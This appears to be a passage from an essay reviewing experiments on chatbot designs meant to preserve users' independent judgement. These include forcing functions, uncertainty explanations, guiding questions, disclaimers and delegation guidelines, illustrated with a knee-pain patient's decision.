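Nobody has shown that people who practise these methods become better at deciding when to trust a chatbot. Van Es describes two workshops on tool criticism. In one, participants changed the rules of a card game built from a dataset to see how the rules affected what they could learn from the data. In the other, they looked for ways a chat platform hurt its users and designed bots to help. Such exercises may well make people more thoughtful about software, but they aren't tests with right and wrong answers.

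A simple experiment could test whether comparing chatbot replies improves students' judgement. A teacher could randomly choose half a class to spend an hour comparing twenty replies to one question while the other half studied something else. A week later, all the students would judge a new set of chatbot answers, half of them wrong. The training would have worked if the first group accepted fewer wrong answers than the second without rejecting more right ones. But seeing how much the wording varies might lead students to distrust all replies, even though replies can differ in most of their words and still give the same sound advice.

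Most patients will never compare a hundred replies, but someone could do it for them, as consumer groups test washing machines. Berry's earlier essay *Explanatory publics* (2021) argues that defending democracy requires that people can demand a justification for the frameworks of knowledge that affect them. Physiotherapists and humanities scholars could put this into practice on a small scale by publishing a yearly analysis of what chatbots tell people with knee pain. This would support patients' judgement only indirectly, by telling them which questions the chatbots usually fail to ask.

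The physiotherapists would be essential, because comparing outputs shows what a model does consistently, and a model can be consistently wrong. Many of the heroines in the Norwegian stories are called Freya and wander through forests of tall pines beside the fjords. A reader who knew nothing about Norway could read all fifty stories and find them consistent. Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Bergen, knew that Freya is a very rare name in Norway and that such forests seldom grow next to fjords.

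## What kinds of assistance leave people judging for themselves?

A yearly report on what chatbots tell people with knee pain would help the patient only if she read it before deciding. Designers could also change the conversation so that she does some of the weighing while she gets the advice. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, which require very different amounts of effort from the user.

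### Answering first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, delay the AI's answer or make people ask for it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a short pause can make a doctor consider a second diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI was correct 75% of the time. In one design, people answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

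When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Over all the meals, however, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on one meal in four, these averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy on the other meals from about 72% to (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%. If the same rates applied to a chatbot that gives the right advice to 88 people in every hundred, forcing would lead about four more of those 88 to decide wrongly and about two more of the other twelve to decide correctly. That could still be worthwhile if following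 bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested the timing directly in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people seven documents, some of them unreliable, about a company's proposal for dealing with polluted water, and had them write an essay justifying a decision on the proposal. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for made-up information and repetition.

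| When people could use the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had ten minutes, those with the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it only at the end. When they had thirty minutes, those who got it at the end did better, but no two groups differed significantly. The abstract's claim that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time is therefore stronger than these comparisons support. The evidence on memory is a little firmer, since people who had the chatbot for the full thirty minutes remembered significantly less of the documents than those who never had it.

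Late access had one clear benefit. People who worked alone for twenty minutes before getting the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but divided them more evenly between the two sides. The patient has weeks to decide about her worn meniscus, so she could write down what she thinks and why before asking the chatbot what she has missed.

### Explaining why the model is unsure

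Most explanations give reasons for the model's answer, but an uncertainty explanation describes what raises or lowers the model's confidence in it. For example, the chatbot might tell the patient that a trial supports physiotherapy but excluded people whose knees lock, and that she hasn't mentioned whether hers does.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Show me the evidence*, which is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Their program finds passages in a claim and its sources that agree or conflict and that affect the model's certainty. The model then describes how each agreement or conflict raises or lowers its certainty. The researchers showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two source documents. Half the verdicts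 were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

People used 32% of the wrong verdicts when they read an uncertainty explanation, 39% when they read an ordinary explanation, and 36% when they saw only the percentage. These differences were not statistically significant. People who read uncertainty explanations also used slightly fewer of the right verdicts, so they were hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

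Some of the explanations were hard to follow. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, and one source was an article whose headline denied that a professor had said this. In the uncertainty explanation, the headline counted as evidence against the claim, but the words "never generate" counted as evidence for it, even though the headline quotes them only to reject them. This may accurately describe the model's confused reasoning, but it doesn't help the reader much.

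The source documents mattered more. Participants reported using them in 68% of their decisions, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people never clicked a link. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, which may account for much of the difference. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading of these documents. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

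The researchers originally asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The first three testers often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. Three people are too few to prove much, but the original design is relevant to encouraging independent judgement because these testers made up their own minds when they had the evidence and time to read it.

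### Asking questions

A chatbot can also question the patient and leave the conclusion to her. Koralus prefers this kind of philosophical inquiry to rhetoric. The chatbot might ask whether her knee ever gets stuck, or what she would lose if she couldn't work for six weeks. The assistant in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) works this way, helping students study climate policy without making the decision for them. Its instructions are to press for evidence, raise objections the students have missed, and have them compare the options against stated criteria.

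The evidence that such questions improve judgement is still weak. *SocraticAI* (2025) describes a tutor in a programming course at Ashoka University in India. Over three weeks, students moved from complaints such as "My code doesn't work" to precise questions about where a program should stop. But beginners would probably learn to ask better questions in three weeks of any programming course, and the paper describes no comparison group.

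In their four-week study of fake news, Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at judging news on their own (a correlation of 0.46), while people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start were worse (−0.31). Both results fit the theory, but people whose chatbot checked claims against other sources were also worse (−0.35), even though such checking is not a bad habit. The correlations may instead arise because the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already doing well and gave more facts to those who were struggling.

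Questions can also come after the AI has done its work and before the user accepts it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none.

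A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the order of the four groups for accuracy. In this analysis, people also judged faulty drafts more accurately than sound ones, although the raw figures show the opposite. The analysis may have counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result is a reason to test questions about assumptions again, but it only weakly supports building them into a product.

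### Warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two designs that demand more of the user, in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice came with a disclaimer to verify it because "I may not have complete information about your context". A second group saw red or pink highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

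The table shows how often people answering questions from the American law-school admission test switched to the advised answer when it differed from their first one.

| Design | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

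The two demanding designs made people more cautious about all advice, right or wrong. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. That is a surprisingly good result for one sentence, and it may not last. It comes from just two law-school questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly help when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, an effect called alarm fatigue. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times.

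The first row also shows a limit of answer-first designs. Everyone in this experiment had committed to an answer, and those who then saw plain advice still followed it more than half the time when it was wrong. Committing to an answer gives people something to compare the advice with, but it doesn't tell them which is right.

### Guidelines on what to delegate

All these designs leave the user to judge one reply at a time. González Barman, Wood and Pawlowski (2024), in *Beyond transparency and explainability*, argue that most users would gain more from guidelines on which tasks to give a language model. Learning which words in a prompt influenced the output doesn't tell a user what to type next. They compare users to drivers, who need to know the rules of the road but not how an engine works.

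They want guidelines to suit a particular audience and task, to take little mental effort, and to reduce both the number of mistakes and their severity. Researchers should also test whether the guidelines work. For health questions, they recommend treating a model's answer as a starting point and checking important details with a professional. A guideline for the knee patient might look like this:

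| Task | What the guideline would tell her |
|---|---|
| Understanding the words in the scan report | Ask the chatbot |
| Preparing questions for the surgeon | Ask the chatbot, then add your own |
| Choosing between surgery and physiotherapy | Say whether you had an injury, whether your knee locks and what your job involves. Take the reply to a doctor before acting on it |
| Finding out whether the knee truly locks | Have someone examine it |
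| Weighing the coming year against the next ten | Use the chatbot to list what is at stake, but decide for yourself |

This would take her a minute to read, and she would see the question of locking even if the chatbot didn't mention it. It also protects the part of the decision that depends on her values, which no test of the chatbot's medical accuracy would cover.

The comparison with driving has limits, because a company can change how a chatbot works overnight, whereas a car's brakes stay the same. After such a change, a guideline based on last year's mistakes may be wrong. González Barman and colleagues also suggest teaching people to watch for odd phrasing, contradictions and suspicious sources. Those signs are less useful for spotting the convincing errors that Zhu and colleagues found in the most accurate models.

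Somebody also has to find out which tasks are safe to delegate, and explanations could help with that. If researchers discovered that locking rarely influences a chatbot's recommendation, whoever writes the guideline would know to mention it. González Barman and colleagues accept this and say that a sensible guideline will probably start from such research. They object to handing the explanation to the patient and expecting her to know what to do with it.

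They add that poorer people suffer most from a lack of guidelines, because they have fewer other sources of information. But the advice to "check with a professional" is least useful to people who can't afford one or have to wait six months to see one. A guideline for these patients would need to name the symptoms that make it unsafe to wait.

### What AI tutoring adds

Teachers face a similar choice between help that does the work and help that makes students do it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a Stanford University review, looked for studies that could test cause and effect and found only 52 among 1,686 papers, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

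That agrees with the earlier trial in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered exam results while a version that gave hints did no detectable harm. The first edition of the Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), also found tutors more promising when they gave step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers. It had only 20 suitable studies, and much of the research involved adults or short sessions. The first edition found no studies of students in American schools. Five were added in November, but the reviewers still warn against generalising to American schools as a whole.

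More enthusiastic summaries deserve suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of papers that pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 papers reached a favourable conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

A student also has to manage without the tutor later, whereas the patient may never face this choice again. The evidence from tutoring therefore applies better to her physiotherapist than to her.

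### Time, annoyance and unequal benefits

People in Bo's experiment took much longer to work out an unstated answer than to read plain advice. On the bean questions, the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first attempt nearly doubled. People can also find such help irritating. *HelpCoach* (2026) coaches programmers to ask more specific questions and offers them hints, and one participant wrote that sometimes they "just want a quick syntax question answered".

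The benefits may also go mostly to people who need them least, those who already enjoy effortful thinking. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing raised this group's success at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement ingredient, from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The other group's success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier step of finding the ingredient to replace. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The three forcing designs tested failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

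Companies have little commercial reason to accept these drawbacks. In Buçinca's experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. Bo's participants rated the advice as less helpful when any of the designs was added, including the disclaimer that improved their decisions. Ghosh's participants preferred the "what if" questions to the ones about assumptions. A company that chose designs by user ratings could easily discard the most effective one. Some companies study the problem (three researchers on Ghosh's paper work at Microsoft), but a chatbot that asks three questions before it answers has to compete with others that answer immediately.

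### Is imposed effort paternalistic?

The patient could reasonably object that a chatbot that makes her wait or quizzes her for her own good is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with her choices for her benefit and without her consent. She may have decided, on reflection, to put her effort into her job and her children and to take a quick answer about her knee. Forcing her to deliberate in order to protect her autonomy would then override her decision about how to run her life.

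One reply is that users can choose how much effort to make. The button in Buçinca's experiment comes close to this, because people could see the AI's suggestion whenever they liked. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the delay or the answer-first design, though the experiment was too small to show that they work equally well. A chatbot could offer a setting to ask for the user's own view before answering health questions. The patient might switch it on in advance because she knows she will be impatient when her knee hurts.

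The people who would gain most from this setting may never switch it on. A company could turn it on for everyone and let people skip the question with one click, which would take about a second. Having it on by default nudges people, but so does having it off, and the company has to choose a default. The experiments on forcing lasted an hour or less, so they can't show how many people would still be answering the question after a month. People do make an effort when they see a reason to, as Marcoccia and colleagues found when they paid for accuracy.

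The objection is much weaker when a mistake would harm someone else. If the patient's surgeon uses software to read scans, the hospital could require the surgeon to record an opinion before seeing the software's. The surgeon might find this tedious, and sometimes it would be unnecessary. But the rule is there to protect the patient, so it isn't paternalistic towards the surgeon.
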